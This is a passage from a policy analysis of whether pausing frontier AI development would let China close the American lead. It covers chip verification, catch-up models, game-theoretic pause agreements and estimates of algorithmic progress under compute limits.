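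Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If all the missing chips were in China, they would be at least 15 percent of its stock, since the United States now has nine times as many chips as China. China could train in secret with that many, but they would equal only about a sixtieth of the American stock, so it would probably need much better methods to pass the best American models. The danger would be greater if inspectors found far fewer chips. The case against a global halt therefore depends largely on how well inspectors could verify it.

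Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI companies wanted government-backed rules that would bind every company at once and make a slowdown verifiable, because any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

### Amodei's statements in November and December

Amodei's views are relevant to both versions of the argument, and he seemed to change his mind within a week. In his essay of November 30, he gave three reasons for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

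On the evening of December 6 he posted a shorter statement on X. A Chinese technology site summarised it (杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a pause that was truly global and verifiable. He thought such an agreement very unlikely, and even less likely to last, but worth trying for.

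In the same statement, Amodei favoured slowing AI worldwide by other means. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists national regulation, controls on chip exports, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards. He said these could, in an optimistic case, provide one or two more years for safety work.

In both statements he expects that a global pause will not happen, although "infeasible" is stronger than "very unlikely".

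His November and December positions are harder to reconcile on whether a pause is desirable. His worry about authoritarian states disappears if China verifiably stops too, but his other two reasons against a pause remain. A global pause would delay new medicines as much as an American one would, and a pause is less necessary if AI can be built safely without one. Either he was thinking in November of the pauses he considered realistic, which would leave China out, or by December he had decided that the extra time would be worth the delay.

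Anthropic's earlier position makes the first explanation more likely. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company had written in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The wording of Amodei's two statements conflicts, but his policy hardly changed, since in both he wanted slower progress and opposed a unilateral stop. Opponents of a global pause can still cite him to argue that one is unlikely to happen, but no longer to argue that it would be a bad idea.

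### How much of the lead would safety measures cost?

Politicians often use the China argument against safety rules much milder than a pause. Scott Alexander answered them in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that testing a new model for dangerous abilities would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of training it. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total for the rules under discussion to about 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

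A 2 percent increase in costs would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8 times. Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. By that conversion, the cost increase would shorten the lead by three to six days.

This is a good answer to anyone who opposes routine testing because of China, but it doesn't apply to a pause. Alexander discusses pauses separately and points out that most people who want one want it to be mutual. For example, the campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that China would also sign. He accepts that competition with China would be a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially.

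The measures Amodei announced or proposed in November fall between routine testing and a pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated their effects. The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume the waiting periods apply throughout the coming acceleration in AI research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
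|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor | about 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| A 60–90 day wait of the same kind | about 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

Postponing a training run sets a company back only slightly because its research continues in the meantime. But if only American companies adopted the longest wait, the United States could lose up to two months of its four-to-eight-month lead. That would be a substantial loss, though much smaller than the loss from stopping.

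### If China depends on American progress

The actual loss might be smaller, because American companies would also be slowing down the work that Chinese companies copy. mtslive's *America First*, a blog post from summer 2026, takes this idea furthest. It points out that some people who fear China will overtake the United States also say that China advances by copying American models. If they are right about the copying, Chinese companies may be able to follow but not take the lead. The United States could then slow AI everywhere by slowing itself, without a treaty.

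The post acknowledges that this is speculation. Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use, and nobody knows how much of a new Chinese model's ability comes from American work. The post suggests measuring this.

Even if Chinese progress depends heavily on American work, the gap still narrows. Suppose China is six months behind and normally advances as fast as the United States, with half of its progress coming from American work. If American companies stop and that half disappears at once, China advances at half its former speed and catches up with American models in twelve months instead of six. In practice it would probably catch up sooner, because it could still copy existing American models.

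China would fail to catch up only if it made no progress of its own and could no longer copy existing American models. If it could only copy, it would draw close to the United States and then stop. The dependence argument is therefore a good reply to the fear that China would race far ahead during an American halt, but a weak one to the fear that it would catch up. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants AI to advance more slowly, but it would not satisfy Johnson, who is defending the American lead.

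mtslive also suggests that American companies could slow the release of new abilities to the public without slowing their internal work nearly as much. This would give Chinese companies less to copy and might preserve the lead. But it would do little about the danger that prompted the calls for a slowdown, since the attack on Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's internal testing.

### Whether the lead is long enough to be useful

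The AI Futures Project accepts that the American lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion from Johnson. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead. An agreement with China is therefore probably necessary even if the United States keeps its entire lead.

Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. The United States could use its lead for safety work and finish roughly level with China if that work took a few months, but no plausible lead would be long enough if it took a decade.

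The AI Futures Project's plan is most exposed to the catch-up argument in the order of its steps, because it begins with the unilateral halt that Johnson and Amodei both reject. Under the plan, the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

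If China carried on at full speed, each month of that halt would shrink the American lead in models by about a month. Negotiators would have perhaps four to eight months before China caught up, and less if it stole an American model. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty that needs inspectors in both countries' data centres.

Bessent would expect the halt to weaken the American position in those talks. In his June speech he said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to keep its lead (观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026) is a critical Chinese account). Lifland, by contrast, expects Beijing to take an American proposal more seriously if American companies have already stopped.

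The record so far doesn't settle this. The two governments agreed to AI talks after Trump visited China in May, while the United States was ahead, as Bessent's theory predicts. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that by November they had arranged to share testing practices and warn each other of serious incidents, but had not committed to slowing down. This may be partly because of Trump, who said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

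Washington could test Lifland's theory with a pause of a month or two, announced in advance, that would continue only if China joined. If Beijing refused, the United States would lose roughly a month or two of its lead in models and keep its advantage in chips. That loss would matter when the lead may be as short as four months, but it would be much smaller than Johnson's warning implies.

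## How quickly a follower closes on a leader that has stopped

If American companies stopped and Chinese companies did not, Lifland and colleagues expect the American lead would last about a year, even though they put its current size at four to eight months. They think much of China's progress depends on American work, so Chinese companies would have less and less to copy once the Americans stopped.

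In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models catch-up time, the number of months a leader could stand still before a follower that keeps working draws level. Gan takes a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time from Lifland and colleagues, who offered both figures as judgments. The model can show what else must be true if China would need a year, and how the answer changes if it wouldn't, but it can't confirm the estimate.

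### A formula for catch-up time

The follower gains on a stopped leader in two ways. Each month, its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances by copying, publication, hiring or theft, also closes a fixed share, *d*, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the follower gains *a* + *dG* in a month.

Diffusion therefore slows as the gap narrows, while the follower's own research carries on at the same rate. If the gap is G₀ on the day the leader halts, then *t* months later it is

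G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = dG₀/a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research on the day of the halt. If *u* is 4, the follower gets four times as much from the leader as from its own research.

Before the halt, a follower that keeps pace with the leader covers the gap at a speed of *a* + *dG₀*, so its raw lag is G₀/(a + dG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by that lag leaves an expression that depends only on *u*:

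T / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Without diffusion, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio rises with *u* and has no upper limit. A follower that got nearly all its progress from the leader would close most of the gap quickly, then take a very long time to close the rest.

A six-month lead lasts twelve months only if the ratio is 2. That requires *u* to be about 3.9 and *d* about 0.13, which means diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress on the day of the halt.

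Measured in months of the leader's former progress, the gap starts at 6. The follower at first gains 1.0 a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Six months after the halt, the gap is still 1.9, and diffusion adds only 0.25 a month. The follower is then advancing at less than half its former speed and needs another six months to catch up.

### What the twelve months depend on

The table changes one part of the follower's effort at a time and leaves the initial gap alone.

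| Change | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Diffusion stops completely | 29.5 |
| Diffusion halves | 16.3 |
| The follower's own research halves | 16.4 |
| The follower's own research doubles | 8.2 |

Halving diffusion and halving the follower's research delay catch-up by almost the same amount. This is a coincidence of the numbers, because a small percentage cut in either has the same effect when catch-up time is exactly twice the raw lead. Cutting either by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time.

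In a fuller version of Gan's model, research accelerates. This version follows AI development from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year even before better AI models start to help. Halving diffusion then lengthens the catch-up time only to 14.9 months, because the follower's growing research partly makes up for the loss.

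These are the effects of changing the follower's situation, for example through better security at American laboratories. If diffusion was never as large as 80 percent to begin with, the catch-up time is shorter. Chinese companies have kept within months of the frontier, so if they copied less than the model implies, they must have discovered more themselves, and they would keep doing so after an American halt. Gan calculated the shorter time by keeping the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed fixed while shifting progress from diffusion to research.

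| Share of progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, as a fraction of the leader's | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61 percent | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41 percent | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |

Nobody has measured the diffusion share. Gan inferred it from the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time, and the result is sensitive to both. If catch-up still takes twelve months, a raw lead of four months implies a share of 94 percent, and a raw lead of eight months implies 58 percent. If the share is instead fixed at 80 percent, a four-month lead would last eight months and an eight-month lead would last sixteen.

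The 81 percent figure may be too high. It implies that the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which under the square-root rule corresponds to having 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Parrack estimated that American laboratories' extra compute lets them do research 1.9 times as fast, which would put a Chinese laboratory at 53 percent of American speed. That falls between the last two rows of the table above, so the catch-up time would be six to eight months.

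Parrack's figure is also an estimate, and Chinese laboratories may get less out of each chip than the square-root rule suggests. But counting chips is easier than measuring how much one laboratory learns from another. A year is therefore nearer the optimistic end for the United States, and about seven or eight months is at least as plausible.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep part of its lead. If it advances at speed *v*, the gap settles at (v − a)/d. In the constant-speed example, a leader that dropped to half its former speed would see its lead shrink from six months of progress to about 2.2. If it then halted completely, the follower would draw level in just under seven months, compared with twelve from the original gap.

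The leader keeps some lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. That speed is low if the follower depends heavily on diffusion. In Gan's fuller model, a laboratory at full speed puts half its compute into making models more capable, and it could cut that share to 0.86 percent, half of the 1.7 percent mentioned above, without losing the lead. At 0.85 percent, the leader would take 47 months to finish instead of 18, and the follower would draw level just as it finished. If the leader cut the share to 0.5 percent and put a quarter of its compute into safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

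The minimum share of compute that the leader must keep in capabilities research rises steeply if the follower is better at research than Gan assumes. With Parrack's compute ratio of 3.5 to 1, it would be about 14 percent. Washington should not rely on the lower number. Even if that number is correct, a leader that keeps only the minimum has no time to spare, and would lose its lead if it made any mistake about Chinese progress.

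The timing of the leader's slowdown matters as much as its size. Gan simulated one rule that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and another that lets companies use only older models for research. Both slow the leader mainly in the last stretch before AI surpasses human experts, when progress is fastest. Under the risk cap, the time the follower needs to catch up falls as low as 1.5 months, compared with 9.9 months when both countries race at full speed. The follower nearly catches up just when models are most dangerous, and the chance of a catastrophe from either country's AI rises from 80 percent to 97 percent. If the leader instead devotes 5 percent of its compute to capabilities research and 25 percent to safety throughout, the delay is spread more evenly and the chance falls to 41 percent.

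Those probabilities come from a scenario that starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the leader alone, so they are useful only for comparing rules. They also assume that danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower keeps developing AI afterwards, the same split of 5 percent and 25 percent gives an 86 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent when both countries race.

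### Whether a joint pause also stops copying

This section has so far covered a follower that keeps working. In a joint pause, the effect on the gap depends on which activities the agreement stops. The table applies the constant-speed example to an initial gap of six months of progress.

| What the follower does | Gap after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops research and copying | 6 | 6 | 6 |
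| Stops research but keeps copying | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Carries on with both while the leader waits | 1.9 | 0 | The follower is ahead |

The constant gap in the top row is an assumption. Gan defines compliance as stopping both capability research and the adoption of anything that would make models more capable, so a follower that complies does nothing to close the gap.

An agreement that limited only research or training runs would leave the follower free to copy the leader, as in the middle row. The gap would halve about every five months, or every six and a half months at the slightly lower diffusion rate in Gan's fuller model. It would never reach zero, and the follower could not take the lead, because it would have nobody to copy once it caught up. The smooth curve is a simplification, because copying may need training runs that the agreement forbids, which would slow it down, and stealing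 a complete model would close the gap in a day.

Copying during a pause need not reduce the American lead permanently. In the model, Chinese research and copying together match American speed when the gap is six months. If both countries resumed work at their old speeds after a year, with a gap of 1.2 months, the American lead would grow again because American research would still be faster. The gap would reach about 3.6 months after five months and continue to widen towards six.

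This is some comfort to people who worry about a pause with leaky rules. But if AI goes from automating engineering to surpassing human scientists within 18 months, a country that starts level may not fall far enough behind for the difference to matter. The gap would also settle at a smaller size if China used the pause to add chips faster than the United States did.

### Secret advances and the time to catch them

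The bottom row of the table describes a follower that keeps developing AI while the leader is paused. This could happen because the United States paused alone, or because China signed an agreement and cheated. If China cheats, the United States keeps its lead if it discovers the secret programme and restarts its own before the catch-up time runs out.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time a follower needs to catch up by cheating, even if both countries have complied until then and the gap between them has not changed. Data centres keep growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later begins with more compute. In Gan's fuller model, a follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.61 months if it waits a year and 5.74 months if it waits two.

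An inspection system that was good enough when the agreement was signed may therefore fail later. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret programme would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. An agreement could address this by requiring faster detection each year or by setting an earlier restart date. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should decide when such limits relax. One sensible condition would be that a follower could catch up in less time than inspectors need to find a secret programme.

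To find out how long two countries would choose to stay in a pause, Gan assigns payoffs to the possible outcomes. For each country, survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4. They split control evenly unless one of them breaks out while the other waits. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. From these numbers,

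- mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country,
- an open race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 to each,
- a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that cheats, and
- waiting during the other side's breakout is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With inspections, a country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in that same race, while one that isn't caught in time gets 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

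Inspectors need to reach that 32 percent chance of detection before the catch-up time runs out, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan chose, 1.5 pays for inspectors who would take an average of 18 months to find a secret programme, which deters cheating only if the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months.

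| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Slowest average detection time that still deters, in months | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would be so burdensome that both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0. Even before month 18.9, cooperation isn't guaranteed in the model, because both countries will advance if each expects the other to.

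The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to at least month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. Cooperation would end earlier, in month 10.9, if there were a two-month delay between finding a secret programme and restarting, or if compute doubled every three months instead of six. It would end in month 2.9 if the leader expected to win 60 percent of the control in an open race, because the follower would have less to gain from cooperating. A commitment by both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which inspectors would also check, would extend cooperation to month 25.5.

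The assumed chances of catastrophe also matter, and they are much lower here than in the rest of Gan's scenario, where an open race carries an 80 percent risk. At 80 percent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be believable until six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous, so cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

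The 32 percent is also a low standard for a security treaty, because a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. Limiting that chance to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for in the example. The general result that the time to respond shrinks as compute grows is much more reliable than any particular date.

### How large a secret programme could be

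Gan makes the pessimistic assumption that a follower can run its entire national programme in secret. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes, a little less confidently, that a facility with the power of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to hide, though nobody can rule out a hidden one. Of 20.2 million chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them and could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

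A smaller programme catches up more slowly, but the delay is smaller than the loss of compute would suggest. At a ratio of 9 to 1, China would own about two million of the 20.2 million chips. If it also had all the missing chips, its secret programme could have half as much compute as its open one. By the square-root rule, the secret programme's own research would run at 71 percent of the usual speed, and in the constant-speed example it would catch up in 14 months instead of 12. If inspectors matched Plan A's forecast and missed chips worth only about 15 percent of China's stock, the secret programme would need 18 months.

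This is because most of the follower's progress in this example comes from diffusion, and the calculation assumes that a small project can copy as quickly as a large one. That would be true of a stolen model, which needs few chips to store, but it is less likely for methods that researchers have to test and adapt. Hiding a programme therefore probably slows a follower more than these figures suggest. Even so, limiting the number of missing chips is not enough to stop a follower from catching up with a leader that has stopped, so the agreement has to limit copying too.

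### Why the leader might still finish first

A follower that overtakes a paused leader can still finish behind it. Gan considers a 36-month pause that the leader observes throughout and the follower violates from the first day. The follower passes the frozen American model after 12 months. It then has nobody to copy from, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the speed the leader would manage at the same level. When the leader restarts at month 36, it has 64 times as much compute as at the beginning and does research eight times as fast. It finishes at month 39.6, doing in 3.6 months what would have taken 18. On the same equations, the follower would finish by its own research in about month 48.

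If the goal is to be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, a country does not benefit from cheating in this scenario. The agreement game applies when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use the world's best model for cyberattacks or weapons research for two years. Gan assumes that a temporary lead has this value, but that does not follow from the model of research.

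This reassuring result depends on the follower being very weak at research. Suppose China does research at 53 percent of American speed, as Parrack's estimate implies, and could run its whole programme in secret. It would pass the frozen frontier after about seven months and finish at around month 28, eight months before the Americans were due to restart. The United States would then finish second if it sat out the full pause, so the outcome would depend on whether the Americans detected the programme in time.

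### What other models find

Most other models of AI races leave copying out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, up to a common maximum speed. Safety improves at a steady but slower rate, and whenever the best model is ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

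If the leader stops, a follower moving at full speed closes a six-month gap in six months, even without copying. If the leader instead slows to half speed so that safety work can keep up, the follower takes twelve months. The leader may choose to let its rival catch up when the risk of disaster is high enough, because it then does better if both move at a safe pace together than if it stays ahead and exposes both to danger.

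Whether a leader does better by slowing down depends on how its rival behaves after catching up. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. So the leader keeps racing, although both companies would be better off if both slowed down.

Hidden progress makes cooperation harder in this model too, but for a different reason. A company that can hide a new AI model from its rival for some months can build a lead in that time. With a six-month delay and safety improving at half of full speed, the lead would be three months. Fudenberg and Koh find that this lead lasts, because the rival cannot go faster than the cheater. In Gan's model, a follower that gains the lead by cheating can lose it again, because the former leader is better at research. Giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models,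 the first step in Amodei's plan, would shorten the delay.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares a moratorium with a race that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Each country chooses only once, so the model doesn't measure how long catching up takes, but the size of the gap still affects the choice. When the countries are nearly level, both are most tempted to race, because a small extra effort could decide who wins. When one is well ahead and moderately afraid of catastrophe, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Both pause only if they consider a loss of control bad enough compared with losing the race.

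Gan also finds that agreements are harder to keep between equals. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything, which leaves too little time for any agreement at the baseline price of monitoring. If the two are also equal in capability, a country that cheats moves ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a short lead would not be decisive. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if a twelve-month lead were needed to be decisive, but it could not begin if six months were enough.

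A pause that lets China narrow the gap by copying would therefore become harder to sustain over time. In the constant-speed example, with research stopped but copying allowed, the catch-up time after a secret advance would fall below the critical 6.89 months about seven months into the pause, even if neither country added chips. The United States would then have reason to leave the agreement long before China drew level. China has reason to accept limits on copying if it wants the pause to last.

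## Whether better algorithms would close the gap under a compute limit

Chinese laboratories have less training compute, so to catch up without copying, they would have to improve their methods faster than American laboratories, which have more chips for testing ideas.

### What better methods add when compute is fixed

Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the result effective compute, which can keep growing even when training compute is fixed.

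Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and related each model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

C = k ln F + b

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. With compute fixed, capability can rise only through *b*, which grew by about 0.30 units a year among frontier models. Overall, frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If methods kept improving at the same rate, freezing training compute would slow the frontier by a little under half. But the slowdown might be as small as a tenth or as large as four fifths, because the yearly gain with compute fixed could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

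Other evidence points to a larger cut. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold at the frontier of their data. They expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute stops growing.

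### How fast methods are improving

The figures from Ho and colleagues imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, twice as fast as the historical estimate behind MIRI's treaty draft. Other researchers have used quite different methods and got quite different answers.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the smallest training run that had reached each level of capability and how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, combining the published model designs and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) added up the effects of individual inventions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) surveyed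 earlier estimates and offered a best guess.

The last column of the table shows how long a ninefold gain would take at each rate, which would be enough to make up for having a ninth of the leader's training compute.

| Source | What it estimates | Efficiency gain per year | Time for a ninefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions at the scale of large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 3 years |
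| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.4 times | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models | 6 times (1 to 50) | 1.2 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 1 year |
| MIRI | Expected fall in the cost of matching an existing model | 20 times (2 to 200) | 9 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. Patel and Han used models too small to benefit from some inventions and left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened. MIRI's rate describes how fast others can reproduce an existing capability, which can be very fast when a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier language model's abilities while using 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent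 excludes the compute used to train the original, and a laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

A threefold gain each year is a reasonable middle estimate for discoveries that a country makes itself, though the evidence fits anything from twofold to tenfold.

"Better algorithms" is also a slightly misleading name for these gains, because they include better training data. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of improvements in training data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while six years of improvements in model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Better data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. But if the result holds at larger scales, much of the progress under a compute limit would come from collecting and filtering data.

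### How much compute it takes to find better methods

Finding new methods takes experiments that run on chips, so a low enough limit on compute should slow the search. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI tried to find out how low the limit would have to be. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each innovation, he went back to the original paper, added up the FLOP its researchers had used across all the models they trained, and noted the speed of their hardware.

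Many of the experiments were small. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware, including a technique for spreading training across many chips that used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

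Barnett then counted how many innovations researchers could still have made under various limits. A cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Twenty-four of the 36 innovations on his list took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, the level below which MIRI's treaty draft requires no approval for a training run. All 36 took less than the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Its limits on training runs would have prevented none of them, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research.

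The finding is weaker for recent work. Of the eight innovations on the list that date from 2024, only one took less than 10^22 FLOP. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, such innovations will typically take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap at that level might slow progress, but it would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

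It isn't clear whether recent innovations needed as much compute as they used or whether laboratories used it because they had it. Under a cap, researchers would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones earlier, so the count of innovations may exaggerate what a cap would prevent. It could also understate the effect, because it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at full scale, and whatever closed laboratories keep secret. The count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer.

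Barnett similarly expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough hardware for it. China's stock of chips, perhaps two million, is certainly far above the caps he considered. A compute limit would therefore leave China able to improve its algorithms, though Barnett's count does not show whether it could do so as fast as the United States.

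### Whether better methods favour the leader or the follower

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects that occur when better methods lower the cost of training. Under the access effect, reaching a given level of performance takes less money over time, so followers can reproduce what only leaders could do before. Under the performance effect, a given budget produces better performance, so leaders can reach new capabilities first.

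In their account, leaders often pull further ahead because they also increase their spending and keep some discoveries to themselves. A freeze at each developer's current level would stop training compute from growing, so developers could no longer use cheaper chips for larger training runs. The leader would keep its existing advantage in scale and any methods that nobody else had. If all developers instead faced the same compute limit, those methods would eventually be the leader's only advantage.

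Suppose the leader trains with 9 units of compute and the follower with 1, and the follower's algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After two years the follower has 9 units of effective compute, enough to match the models the leader has today. The follower will have caught up by then only if the leader's methods haven't improved. If they have improved just as quickly, the leader has 81 units of effective compute and the ratio is still 9 to 1.

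Leaks can also close the gap, but only if they run mainly in one direction. If each country learned everything the other discovered, they would have the same methods, and the leader would still have nine times the compute. Suppose instead that the follower learns everything the leader discovers, leaks nothing, and makes entirely different discoveries of its own. Its efficiency then rises ninefold a year while the leader's rises threefold, so the follower catches up in two years. In practice the two countries would make many of the same discoveries, so catching up would take longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that American laboratories can also learn from Chinese ones, particularly when the Chinese models are open.

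Under the formula from Ho and colleagues, a ninefold difference in effective compute corresponds to about 0.37 units of capability, or eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. That is close to the measured American lead, though the estimate depends on a very uncertain value of *k*. With training compute frozen, the frontier would advance at only 0.30 units a year, and the same gap would equal about fifteen months of progress. So if neither side copied the other and both improved their methods equally fast, a freeze in place would preserve the capability gap and nearly double the lag in months, which is roughly the outcome Chinese critics fear.

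China would need a ninefold advantage in methods to close the gap by research alone, and differences that large exist. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got about 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. But the largest advantages were mostly in smaller models. The data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were still new.

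A shortage of compute could push Chinese laboratories to take risks on unusual methods that use less of it. Epoch AI still thinks laboratories with more compute are more likely to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI doubts that better methods, including copying, can fully make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

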